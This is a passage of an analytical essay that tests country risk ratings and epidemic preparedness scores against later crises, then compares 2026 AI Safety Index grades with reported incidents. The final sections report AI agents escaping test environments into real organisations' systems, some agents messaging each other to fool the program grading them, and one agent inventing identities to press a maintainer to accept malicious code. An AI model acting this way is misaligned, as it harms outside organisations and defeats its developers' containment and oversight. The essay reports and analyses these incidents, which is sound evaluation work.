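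Sy (2003), in *Rating the Rating Agencies*, reached a similar conclusion about emerging markets using a different definition. Sy counted a debt crisis whenever the extra interest on a government's foreign debt rose above ten percentage points. After 1994, downgrades and warnings of possible downgrades came before these debt crises, but ratings did not anticipate currency crises. The definition favors the agencies somewhat, because a downgrade can itself raise the interest a government pays, so downgrades may have partly caused some of the crises that followed them.

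Sy and Reinhart disagree about how closely currency crises and defaults are linked. Reinhart found that 84% of defaults came within two years of a currency crisis, and that 46% of currency crises in developing countries led to a default within two years. Sy, who used high interest rates instead of actual defaults, found no close link. If Sy is right, the agencies' failure to warn of currency crises matters less to lenders.

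Reinhart's results all concern changes in ratings, but the level of a rating contains much more information about default. According to the IMF (2015), every government debt that had defaulted since 1975 was already rated speculative grade (BB+ or lower on Standard and Poor's scale) one year earlier. That figure comes from the IMF's 2010 stability report, and more recent data show nearly the same result.

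S&P Global Ratings (2025), formerly Standard and Poor's, publishes the default record of every government it has rated since 1975. The table covers foreign-currency debt through the end of 2024. A country-year is one country in one year. The counts were calculated separately from the agency's percentages and yearly totals.

| Rating at the start | Country-years | Defaults within one year | Default rate over one year | Default rate over three years |
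|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 630 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 540 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| A | 515 | 0 | 0% | 0.2% |
| BBB | 592 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| BB | 582 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| B | 762 | 20 | 2.6% | 10.6% |
| CCC or CC | 80 | 25 | 31.3% | 46.9% |
| **All** | **3,701** | **48** | **1.3%** | |

The default rates rise with every step down from BBB, and only one of the 48 defaults was by a government rated investment grade (BBB- or higher) at the start of the year it defaulted. This was presumably Russia, which started 2022 at BBB- and was in default by April, after it invaded Ukraine and was sanctioned. In 2024 the only foreign-currency default was by Ukraine, which was already rated CCC.

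The same counts allow a comparison with the bankers' ratings, if a low grade at the start of the year counts as an alarm:

| Alarm | Defaults called, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 3,653 | Noise-to-signal ratio | Chance of default after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB or lower | 47 | 1,377 | 0.38 | 3.3% |
| B or lower | 45 | 797 | 0.23 | 5.3% |
| CCC or CC | 25 | 55 | 0.03 | 31.3% |

All three alarms have a better ratio than the best indicators of currency crises, but the alarms that are less often false also miss more defaults. A lender that avoids every borrower rated BB or below will escape almost every default but also turn away more than a third of the borrowers that would have paid. If the lender instead waits for a CCC rating, it will rarely act on a false alarm, but it will be holding the debt in almost half of the defaults.

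The CCC alarm is also less useful than its ratio suggests. Agencies give grades that low when a government is already in obvious difficulty, and by then its bond prices have usually collapsed. An alarm at the B grade would be more valuable because those governments' troubles are less obvious. But a B-rated government defaulted in only one year out of 38, and 87% of governments rated B still had that grade a year later.

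S&P Global Ratings measures the accuracy of its ratings with a Gini ratio, which shows how close they come to a perfect ranking, with every government that defaults rated below every government that does not. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and one no better than chance scores zero. Its foreign-currency ratings have averaged 90% over one year, 81% over three, 77% over five and 71% over ten. For debt in a government's own currency, the average falls from 88% over one year to 61% over ten. S&P calculates these figures itself and decides what counts as a default, though it could not easily hide one.

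The record covers half a century and 3,701 country-years but includes only 48 defaults, and 45 of those provide almost all the evidence about the lower grades. The four editions of the *AI Safety Index* contain fewer than 36 overall grades in total. Even if AI companies cause serious harm much more often than countries default, nobody will be able to draw up a comparable table for AI developers for some time.

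### Political losses

There are fewer clear records of political harm than of default. Bekaert and colleagues used claims filed with the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, an American government agency that insured companies against political risk. The claims covered losses such as property that a government seized, damage from political violence, and local money that a company could not convert into dollars. They took the first claim since 1984 from each of 20 countries and examined ICRG's political rating over the 48 months before the event. They subtracted the average rating for emerging markets to remove movements that affected the whole group.

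On average, the 20 countries had worse ratings than other emerging markets throughout the four years, and the gap widened as the event approached. The median showed the same pattern, so a few very large declines don't explain the result. The decline was also visible over one, two or three years. This is the best evidence that a political rating can fall early enough to give useful warning.

This evidence is incomplete because every country in this part of the study had an insurance claim. Bekaert and colleagues did not count the countries whose ratings fell for four years without any insured loss, so nobody can calculate a false alarm rate or a noise-to-signal ratio. Insurance claims are also a small sample of political harm, since many companies never buy political risk insurance.

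Bekaert and colleagues' second test compared ratings with later news in 43 emerging markets, both calm and troubled. They searched English-language news for terms related to nine kinds of political trouble, including broken contracts, harm to foreign staff and insurgency, and divided the number of such stories by the number of all stories about the country. Poor political ratings were linked to more bad news a year later and, more weakly, three and five years later. The link was strongest for wars and unrest. Moving from a fairly safe rating (the 25th percentile of risk) to a fairly dangerous one (the 75th) went with about half the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles of bad news.

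Some of this link must come from persistence, because a country with an insurgency has a poor rating this year and will probably have an insurgency next year as well. The link remained after the researchers statistically corrected for persistence in the news. They also split the rating into four groups of components, which fit the data less well than the total once they allowed for the extra variables. This gives some support to PRS Group's practice of adding the political components together.

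Linder and Santiso (2003), in *Not Everything that Counts Can be Counted*, used individual cases instead of averages to examine whether ICRG's ratings had shown the weaknesses that led to Brazil's financial crisis of 1999, Peru's political crisis of 2000 and Argentina's economic collapse of December 2001. Their results were mixed. Case studies like these can show why a rater missed something, but three crises are too few to calculate a meaningful hit rate, and a study made up only of crises can't produce a false alarm rate.

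### Ranking and timing

Bekaert and colleagues do not recommend using ICRG to predict a particular event in a particular country. They compare it to corporate bond ratings. A portfolio of junk bonds reliably has many more defaults than a portfolio of highly rated bonds, even though the ratings do not precisely predict which bonds will default.

A rater can be very good at ranking, which means giving worse ratings to the countries that have more crises, and still fail at timing, which means lowering a country's rating before its own crisis. For example, a rater might rate 100 countries once and never change the ratings. Twenty countries get a bad rating, and in each year that follows, five of those twenty have a crisis while the other 80 countries have none. If a bad rating counts as an alarm, this rater catches every crisis and raises false alarms in 15 of the 95 calm cases each year, a ratio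 of 0.16. If only a downgrade counts as an alarm, the rater never raises one and so misses every crisis.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from whether they looked at changes in ratings or at their level. Reinhart and colleagues tested changes and found little link to crises, while S&P Global Ratings reports defaults by rating level and finds a strong link. Reinhart also wrote that ratings do well at telling borrowers apart at a given moment. In the bankers' survey, for example, emerging markets averaged 38 points out of 100 at the time of a currency crisis, compared with 76 for rich countries, none of which defaulted.

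Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from which crises they count. S&P Global Ratings counts defaults, the event its ratings are about, whereas the least favourable studies count currency swings or financial crises in general. Reinhart's tests on defaults are especially useful because they both look at timing and count the right event. The agencies predicted defaults better than currency crises, but not well enough for a lender to rely on their ratings. The fall in ICRG's political rating before insured losses is more encouraging, but without a count of false alarms, we can't tell how reliable that warning is.

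The agencies would not regard all of this as a failure, because they set out to rank borrowers. The IMF explains that the three large agencies claim only that borrowers in a lower grade are more likely to default than borrowers in a higher one. They do not attach a specific probability of default to each grade. *Sovereign credit ratings*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives one reason: agencies that focus on the order do not have to choose between accurate ratings and stable ones. If a world recession makes every government riskier, the order may stay the same, in which case no grade has to change.

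Users often want a probability anyway and supply one themselves. The same paper gives the example of the euro area's central banks, which must decide what collateral to accept from banks. Their threshold in effect equated a BBB rating with a 0.4% chance of default within a year. The paper says this figure may fit recent data, but that the agencies would not endorse it.

A 2012 IMF working paper, *Are Rating Agencies Powerful?*, found that the major agencies ranked governments reasonably well by their risk of default, but that their ratings did not stay stable during the global financial crisis. It suggested that agencies should give more weight to how well a government would cope under stress.

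Whether a good ranking is enough depends on the user's decision. A fund that owns the bonds of fifty governments can charge the risky ones more interest and expect the losses to average out. A company whose only foreign factory was in Egypt in 2010 needed advance warning of the uprising a few months later, which surprised most forecasters. The owner of a new mine needs the rating on the first day to stay informative for decades, because a mine is hard to sell after a downgrade. Of the governments that S&P Global Ratings graded BB, 14% had defaulted 15 years later, 41% had a better rating, and only a quarter were still at BB.

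## Why the warnings failed

A rater with no reason to hide bad news can still miss a crisis. In 2011, uprisings brought down the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Sottilotta's *Concept and Measurement of Political Risk* compared the ratings that countries in the region had received beforehand. In the table below, the riskiest country has a rank of 1. SACE is an Italian export credit agency, which insures companies that do business abroad.

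| Rater and date | Tunisia | Egypt | Countries ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS Group, October 2010 | 93rd | 32nd | 140 |
| Economist Intelligence Unit, 2009–10 | 134th | 106th | 165 |
| SACE, 2008 | 109th | 62nd | 209 |

Libya's economy shrank by about 60% in 2011, but none of the three raters had placed Libya among its fifteen riskiest countries. The Economist Intelligence Unit has the least excuse, because it designed its index to measure the threat social protest posed to governments. It had rated Tunisia safer than Italy, France and the United Kingdom.

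Nobody could have foreseen the event that set off the uprisings, when a young Tunisian named Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire on December 17, 2010. Tunisia's president fled within a month, and Egypt's resigned in February. The underlying grievances were much older. Sottilotta points to governments that gave citizens no say in politics and to economic growth that benefited too few of them. An indicator of these conditions would have looked about as bad in 2005 as in 2010, so an investor couldn't have used it to decide which year to leave.

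Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa (2009), in *Anticipating the Next Crisis*, describe nearly every financial crisis as a vulnerability combined with a trigger. In Indonesia in 1997, for example, companies had borrowed heavily abroad and banks had lent too much against property. The trigger was a crisis in Thailand. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that crises are unpredictable because their triggers are, and that forecasters should look mainly for the vulnerabilities.

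This defence is reasonable if a rater had identified a country as vulnerable. PRS Group could use it for Egypt, which it had placed in the riskiest quarter of its list, but not for Tunisia, which it had placed well into the safer half. The raters had misjudged how vulnerable Tunisia was, as well as when its crisis would come.

One likely reason is that a government that suppresses all opposition can look stable until shortly before it falls. Sottilotta quotes a warning from 1981, two years after the Iranian revolution, that an authoritarian regime's past stability doesn't predict its future stability. Raters were also slow to react after unrest began in Tunisia. Between October 2010 and January 2011, PRS Group cut Tunisia's rating sharply but left Egypt's almost unchanged. None of the five rating systems Sottilotta examined seemed to systematically account for unrest spreading between neighbouring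 countries.

### Patterns that stopped holding

The Economist Intelligence Unit's index treated autocracies and democracies as equally stable, and both as more stable than regimes in between. There was good evidence for this at the time, although it looks like a mistake after 2011.

Much of that evidence came from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to forecast instability two years ahead. They counted civil wars, genocides, the sudden failure of democracies and the collapse of central governments. They found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, of which 117 had usable data from two years earlier.

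The researchers borrowed their method from medicine, where it is common in studies of rare diseases. They matched each of the 117 countries with three randomly chosen countries from the same region that had stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they compared it with three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971, using data from 1967 for all four. They then tested a large number of possible predictors and kept only these:

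| Predictor | Comparison | How many times higher the odds of instability are |
|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Partial democracy with bitter factions, compared with full autocracy | 37 |
| Conflict nearby | Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, compared with fewer | 22 |
| Infant mortality | 75th percentile, compared with the 25th | 7 |
| Discrimination by the state | Severe discrimination against a minority, compared with none that severe | 2 |

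The effects multiply, so the odds of instability are about 70 times as high in a partial democracy that has bitter factions and discriminates against a minority as in a full autocracy that does not discriminate. Full autocracies had the lowest odds, though the difference from full democracies was not statistically significant. With these four predictors, the model correctly classified about 80% of the countries that became unstable and 82% of those that stayed stable. Adding income, ethnic diversity, inequality or oil exports did not usefully improve the model.

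Goldstone and colleagues then tested the model on nearly all the world's countries from 1995 to 2004, estimating the size of the effects only from data before each year. If a ranking in the riskiest fifth counts as an alarm, the model caught 18 of the 21 outbreaks of instability and raised 233 false alarms in 1,225 stable cases. Instability followed about 7% of alarms, compared with 1.7% of all cases. The test was not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the four predictors using data that included most of those years. Only four of the 21 outbreaks were new to the researchers, and the model caught three of those.

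The model performed relatively poorly in later years. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that its accuracy had varied a lot over time and had peaked in 1995–2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. The Arab uprisings, which took place in autocracies, were only part of the reason for the later decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems with a model of nonviolent uprisings and another of armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

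Some of the decline may come from how the predictors were chosen. Researchers who try many predictors and keep the best will usually pick some that did well partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new data. But this would explain a drop in accuracy after the test period better than it explains the lower accuracy before it.

Commercial indices may have the same problem. Sottilotta describes a 1994 study in which Howell and Chaddick compared three raters' scores with the losses that American companies suffered in 36 countries between 1987 and 1992. PRS Group's scores fitted the losses best, followed by BERI's and then those of *The Economist*. Another researcher, Nel, tried to repeat the study for 1994 to 2004 and got different results, but used a somewhat different method and choice of countries, so it isn't clear whether the raters' relative accuracy had changed.

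### Forecasting a different event

An accurate index can still fail its users if it forecasts something other than what they fear. The raters that Sottilotta compared defined political risk differently. The Economist Intelligence Unit focused on protests that threaten a government, while SACE focused on political events that cause an investor financial loss or physical damage. The OECD considered whether a government might stop money from leaving the country, as well as wars, revolutions, expropriations, floods and earthquakes. A foreign-owned hotel can lose most of its guests during an uprising without anyone seizing the building or blocking its profits.

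The Political Instability Task Force's definition of instability also leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy, which investors might care about. Goldstone and colleagues counted a transition as peaceful if it caused fewer than 1,000 deaths. This makes sense for a government that wants warning of wars and coups. But Tunisia's economy shrank by 2% in the year of its revolution, and a company that lost money there would have cared little whether the revolution led to elections.

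Forecasters also tend to prepare for the previous crisis. After the emerging-market crises of the 1990s, economists built warning systems around a sudden halt in money from abroad, because sharp reversals of these flows had caused or accompanied most of those crises. The 2007 crisis instead began in the American mortgage market. Ghosh and colleagues recall that many commentators had noticed the rapid rise in house prices, but fewer had understood how losses on risky mortgages could grow into a worldwide crisis through lightly regulated investment banks and similar firms.

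### Bad luck or a bad index

After a surprise, a rater can also argue that unlikely things sometimes happen. In an article on political forecasting, Waging Nonviolence (2016) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80%. One dry day doesn't prove the forecaster wrong. That would take a long series of forecasts. If the forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on 100 days, for example, it should rain on about 80 of them.

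A risk index has to be tested on many cases. A rater might give each of 100 countries a 1% chance of an upheaval in the coming year. Even if those estimates are exactly right and the upheavals are independent, three or more countries will have one in about 8% of years, so a single bad year is weak evidence against the rater.

To find out whether the true annual chance of an upheaval is 1% or 2%, a researcher would need about 1,000 country-years, or ten years of data on all 100 countries. They would expect about 10 upheavals if the chance is 1% and about 20 if it is 2%. If they reject a 1% rating when there are 16 or more upheavals, a correct rating would fail about 5% of the time, and a rating that put the risk at half its true level would fail about 85% of the time. If upheavals spread from country to country, as they did in 2011, the researcher needs more data, because linked upheavals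 provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones.

A single surprise can still help compare raters. If one rater had given Tunisia a 1% chance of revolution and another 10%, the revolution would be a good reason to trust the second more. But the raters in Sottilotta's comparison published ranks or categories, not probabilities. A rater who never stated a probability can blame bad luck after any surprise, and nobody can check whether that excuse is justified.

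Raters can also point out that financial markets, where people bet their own money, missed many of the same crises. Markets gave little warning of the currency crises of the 1980s and 1990s. Ghosh and colleagues list the mispricing of risk among the weaknesses that led to the American crisis of 2007. When the revolt in Libya began in February 2011, shares in Eni, an Italian oil company with operations there, had their biggest fall since July 2009, so shareholders had apparently not expected it either. These failures suggest that the crises were hard to foresee with the information available, but that doesn't make the ratings more useful to someone who relied on them.

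### The Global Health Security Index

Most AI scorecards grade preparations for a disaster that has not yet happened. The Global Health Security Index did the same for epidemics, and COVID-19 tested it within months of its publication in October 2019. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security created the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It used publicly available information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 points, and the average was 40.2.

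Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with better scores tended to have higher death rates. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the scores with COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, and found a correlation of +0.31. The score was not a significant predictor once they adjusted for other differences between countries, such as age. The share of people aged 65 or over was a significant predictor, with each extra percentage point associated with a 10% higher death rate. The scores also did little to explain how quickly countries detected their first case, which depended mostly on how many infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

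Two things made this comparison unfair to the index. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. These countries also have better laboratories and records, so they counted more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) reports that in countries with weak testing, the true number of deaths was often 50 to 100 times the official one.

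Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct both problems in 183 countries. Instead of official COVID-19 deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they calculated how many people would have died of COVID-19 in each country if every age group had died at the American rate:

mortality ratio = estimated excess deaths / deaths expected at American rates for each age group

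A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as expected for its age structure. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was +0.11, which was not statistically significant. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with better scores tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. When the researchers also held income constant, a country with five more points on the index had a mortality ratio 0.21 lower on average. They used the 2021 edition of the index, but the results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition, which came out before the pandemic.

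*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* shows the effect of each correction separately, 300 days after a country's first reported case. In the official death counts, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 3% higher death rate. After correcting for missing data, it was associated with a 7% lower death rate, and after also adjusting for age, with a 10% lower one. Only the last result was close to statistical significance.

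The date of the comparison mattered too. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with official death rates in the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. The correlation was +0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, offer a partial explanation: epidemics started earlier in the highly rated countries, which added to the effects of misclassified deaths and older populations.

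The favourable result depends on one set of estimates of excess deaths, however. The relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues replaced their estimates with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They think those two sets rely too heavily on official counts, and they may be right. Some of the researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because they came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to create the index, according to the index's website.

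It is also doubtful that preparation for epidemics was what helped. The index's "risk environment" category, which covers things such as effective government, infrastructure and public trust, had the strongest correlation with the mortality ratio, at −0.59. It was also the only category whose relationship held with all three sets of death estimates. Some indicators that sound much more relevant had weak correlations that were not statistically significant, such as practising emergency plans (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03). The United States ranked first in the index but had only the 41st-lowest mortality ratio among 57 high-income countries.

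*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But the relationship was weaker among rich countries and among emerging economies, and in most years it was no longer significant in either group. Smaller groups make any relationship harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparation was useless. Still, the index seems to have mainly measured how rich and well run a country was.

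Geography could matter more than anything the index measured. A briefing from PHCC, a New Zealand public health centre, reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in places that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with mortality among islands. An island that could close its borders had protection that its score barely reflected.

### When the rated companies change quickly

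Many indicators in scorecards for AI developers change slowly. A safety framework or whistleblowing policy may stay the same for a year, whereas an accident can start with one misconfigured computer or stolen password. A grade based on such documents can at best show that a company is vulnerable.

Predictive patterns are also likely to break down faster for AI developers than for countries. Goldstone and colleagues had data on 117 outbreaks of instability over almost fifty years, yet their model lost accuracy within about a decade. AI developers release new models within months, and these may fail in different ways. A chatbot that only answers questions can give dangerous advice, but a model that operates a computer by itself can also delete files or break into other systems. Even if an indicator predicted harm from chatbots, it might not predict harm from their successors.

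AI developers' safety practices also change quickly. None had a safety framework before September 2023, and a dozen had one by the end of 2025. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* covers evidence only up to June 3, so a customer who consults it in December will see grades for practices from six months earlier, and some may be for models that the companies have since replaced.

The early studies of COVID-19 also show how comparing grades with reported harm could mislead. A developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them will appear to have more than a secretive competitor, just as countries with good laboratories appeared to have more deaths. Several scorecards reward disclosure, so the companies with the best grades may also have the longest lists of known incidents. The most widely used models will probably also have more reported misuse, even if each use is safer. And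 if better-graded companies did cause less harm, the reason might be that they had more money and better engineers, rather than that the practices in the scorecard worked.

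## What the incidents of 2026 show about AI safety scorecards

The Future of Life Institute published the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* on July 7, 2026, using evidence up to June 3. By September 18, the four companies with the best grades, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, had each confirmed that their models had entered the computer systems of real outside organisations during tests. This made it possible, for the first time, to compare the grades in an AI scorecard with a set of serious incidents.

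### What happened and who found out

All of these incidents began in tests of hacking ability. Developers run such tests to learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it. In a common exercise, the model has to break into a practice network and bring back a hidden piece of information. Testers often switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, to measure the most it can do. The test is then safe only if the model can't harm anyone outside the exercise.

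OpenAI's case was the first to become public and the largest. On July 21, the company disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what had happened. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that in tests that began on July 8, the day after the index came out, OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work on a task alone. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that marked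 their work.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They did not examine the company's own investigation or some of the related incidents, and OpenAI was allowed to remove confidential information from their report. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The incidents affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything at the time. An outside testing company, Irregular,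 had built the exercises. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the exercises had a live internet connection, although the models had been told there was none.

Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then ran a much larger search of about 481 million transcripts. It reported in September that this search had found no other case as serious.

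The same fault at Irregular had affected other companies. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI and Meta had both confirmed a breach in one of Irregular's tests. Google did the same on September 18. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and that Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July.

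The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discovered the remaining case in its own tests. Unlike Irregular, it had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

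Nine of the ten runs used Claude Mythos 5. In October the institute published a closer study of that model, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but results were similar for models from other companies.

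### The grades and the incidents compared

| Company | Grade in July 2026 | Confirmed incidents | First confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Four in Irregular's tests, and most of the UK AISI case | July 30 |
| OpenAI | C | Hugging Face, one in Irregular's tests, and one run in the UK AISI case | July 21 |
| Google DeepMind | C | Three companies' systems in Irregular's tests | September 18 |
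| Meta | D+ | One in Irregular's tests | Early August |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- | None by September 18 | |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | None by September 18 | |

There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine. If grades and incidents were unrelated, each group of four would be equally likely to be the one with incidents, so the chance that it would be exactly the top four is 1 in 126, or 0.8%. That is well below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the companies with incidents had the highest grades, which is the opposite of what a safety scorecard should show.

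Scoring the index the way country ratings are scored gives an equally bad result. If an overall grade of D- or lower counts as an alarm, the index raised one for all five companies without a known incident and for none of the four that had one. Its hit rate is zero and its false alarm rate is 100%, the worst possible score.

A reader could also treat any grade below a B as an alarm. All nine companies would then have triggered it, which gives a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 and doesn't help a customer decide which company to avoid. But this reading is fairer in one respect, because the index never rated any of these companies as safe, and none of them scored above a D+ for existential safety.

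The dates also weaken the comparison. Google's breaches took place in May and the first of Anthropic's in January, before the reviewers gave their grades, but the companies had not yet discovered them. Only the attack on Hugging Face and the UK AISI case clearly came after publication. They involved OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest grades. If grades were unrelated to incidents, the chance that the two companies involved would be the top two is 1 in 36, or about 3%.

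### Why the best-graded companies had the incidents

The top four companies differ from the other five in several ways that make an incident more likely, or more likely to become known. The incidents therefore don't show that good grades cause harm, or that a customer should buy from the company with the worst grade.

One difference between the companies is the strength of their models, and weaker models are less able to break into systems. This probably explains only part of the pattern. According to a summary in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, recent open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek are only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Anthropic's January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the summer some of the lower-graded companies may have had models about as capable.

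The number of tests probably matters more. In Anthropic's first review, 6 of 141,006 runs ended in a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a company that did 1,000 runs would have a 4% chance of at least one breach, and a company that did as many as Anthropic would almost certainly have one. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic and other companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more.

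The Future of Life Institute's index rewards outside testing. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. All four companies had breaches in tests that an outside firm ran, and the UK AISI case could happen only because AISI had permission to switch off the developers' filters. A company that never lets outsiders test its models can't have an incident of this kind, but it will get a lower grade for risk assessment.

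Disclosure has a similar effect. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) slightly overstate the case in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* when they argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity, UK AISI reported its own case, and *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news about Google. But the claim does seem true of Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's tests. If Anthropic had not searched its records, its list of breaches in those tests might still be empty. The same openness raises a company's grade, because the index devotes ten of its 37 indicators to information sharing, more than to any other domain.

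A few more disclosures could change the result considerably. If one of the five lower-graded companies announced a similar breach, five companies would have had incidents, and the chance that they would include all of the top four is 5 in 126, or 4%. If two did, the chance would be 12%, and few researchers would see a pattern. More disclosures are a realistic possibility. When Martin asked Irregular in August whether other clients had been affected, the firm declined to say, and Google's name became public six weeks later.

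The calculation also treats the four companies as four separate pieces of evidence, although one fault at one contractor affected them all. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem, and that four companies independently losing control of their models would have been a different problem. If the fault at Irregular counts as one event, the remaining question is which developers hired Irregular, and that depends partly on how much outside testing they do.

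Anthropic at first took a view similar to Constantin's, describing its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of its models. Six weeks later it partly withdrew this. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the breaches, but had concluded that its models were too willing to explain away signs that their targets were real. In the terms Ghosh and colleagues used for financial crises, the internet connection was the trigger and the models' recklessness was a vulnerability. The contractor's clients shared the trigger, but the vulnerability varied from model to model. One of Anthropic's models stopped when it realised that its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 realised this and carried on.

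Finally, the index's stated purpose is to make safety practices visible and comparable, not to forecast incidents. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers in August that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

### What the grades left out

The incidents show that the best grades in the index did not guarantee that a company could keep its models contained during a test. An insurer that had used the index as a forecast and offered discounts to the top four companies would have given them to exactly the companies that later reported breaches.

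The incidents also show which controls mattered. Anthropic listed several missing controls that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely: checking every possible route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs as the tests ran, and limiting where the instructions allowed the models to search. UK AISI had similar gaps. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic only after the agents had acted, and the institute admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

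The index's published findings and its recommendations to the four companies don't cover isolating test environments, monitoring tests live or checking testing contractors. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to restore its promise to pause development and Meta to strengthen its protection of whistleblowers. Its closest advice to these missing measures was that OpenAI should assess the risks of using a model internally before doing so widely. A company could follow all this advice and still accidentally leave a hacking test connected to the internet.

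The institute would have struggled to do better from the outside. Anyone can read a safety framework, but even most of the developer's staff can't see a contractor's network settings. If the institute had used its survey to ask Anthropic in May whether its hacking tests were sealed off from the internet, the company would probably have said yes in good faith and been wrong.

Some practices that earned credit also failed to give a warning. The institute praised Anthropic's "solid evaluations" of its models' ability to scheme, but Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real. A rater can check that a company tests its models and count the kinds of tests, but judging whether those tests would catch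 the next failure is much harder.

Giving each company a single grade also hides differences among its models. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. By contrast, UK AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. A customer could not have learned about either change from the July grades.

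### How long a proper test would take

Suppose that the exposure and disclosure problems disappeared, and that a researcher simply wanted to know whether companies with good grades have fewer incidents. The researcher divides the companies into a better-graded group and a worse-graded group, and counts how many in each have an incident every year. If the true yearly rates are *a* and *b*, the number of company-years needed in each group is roughly:

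company-years per group = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventions of accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and requiring an 80% chance (the study's "power") of detecting a real one. For yearly rates of 10% and 20%, each group needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 196 company-years. Nine companies provide an average of 4.5 company-years per group each year, so the study would take about 44 years.

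| Yearly rates in the two groups | Needed in each group | Time with 9 companies | Time with 140 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
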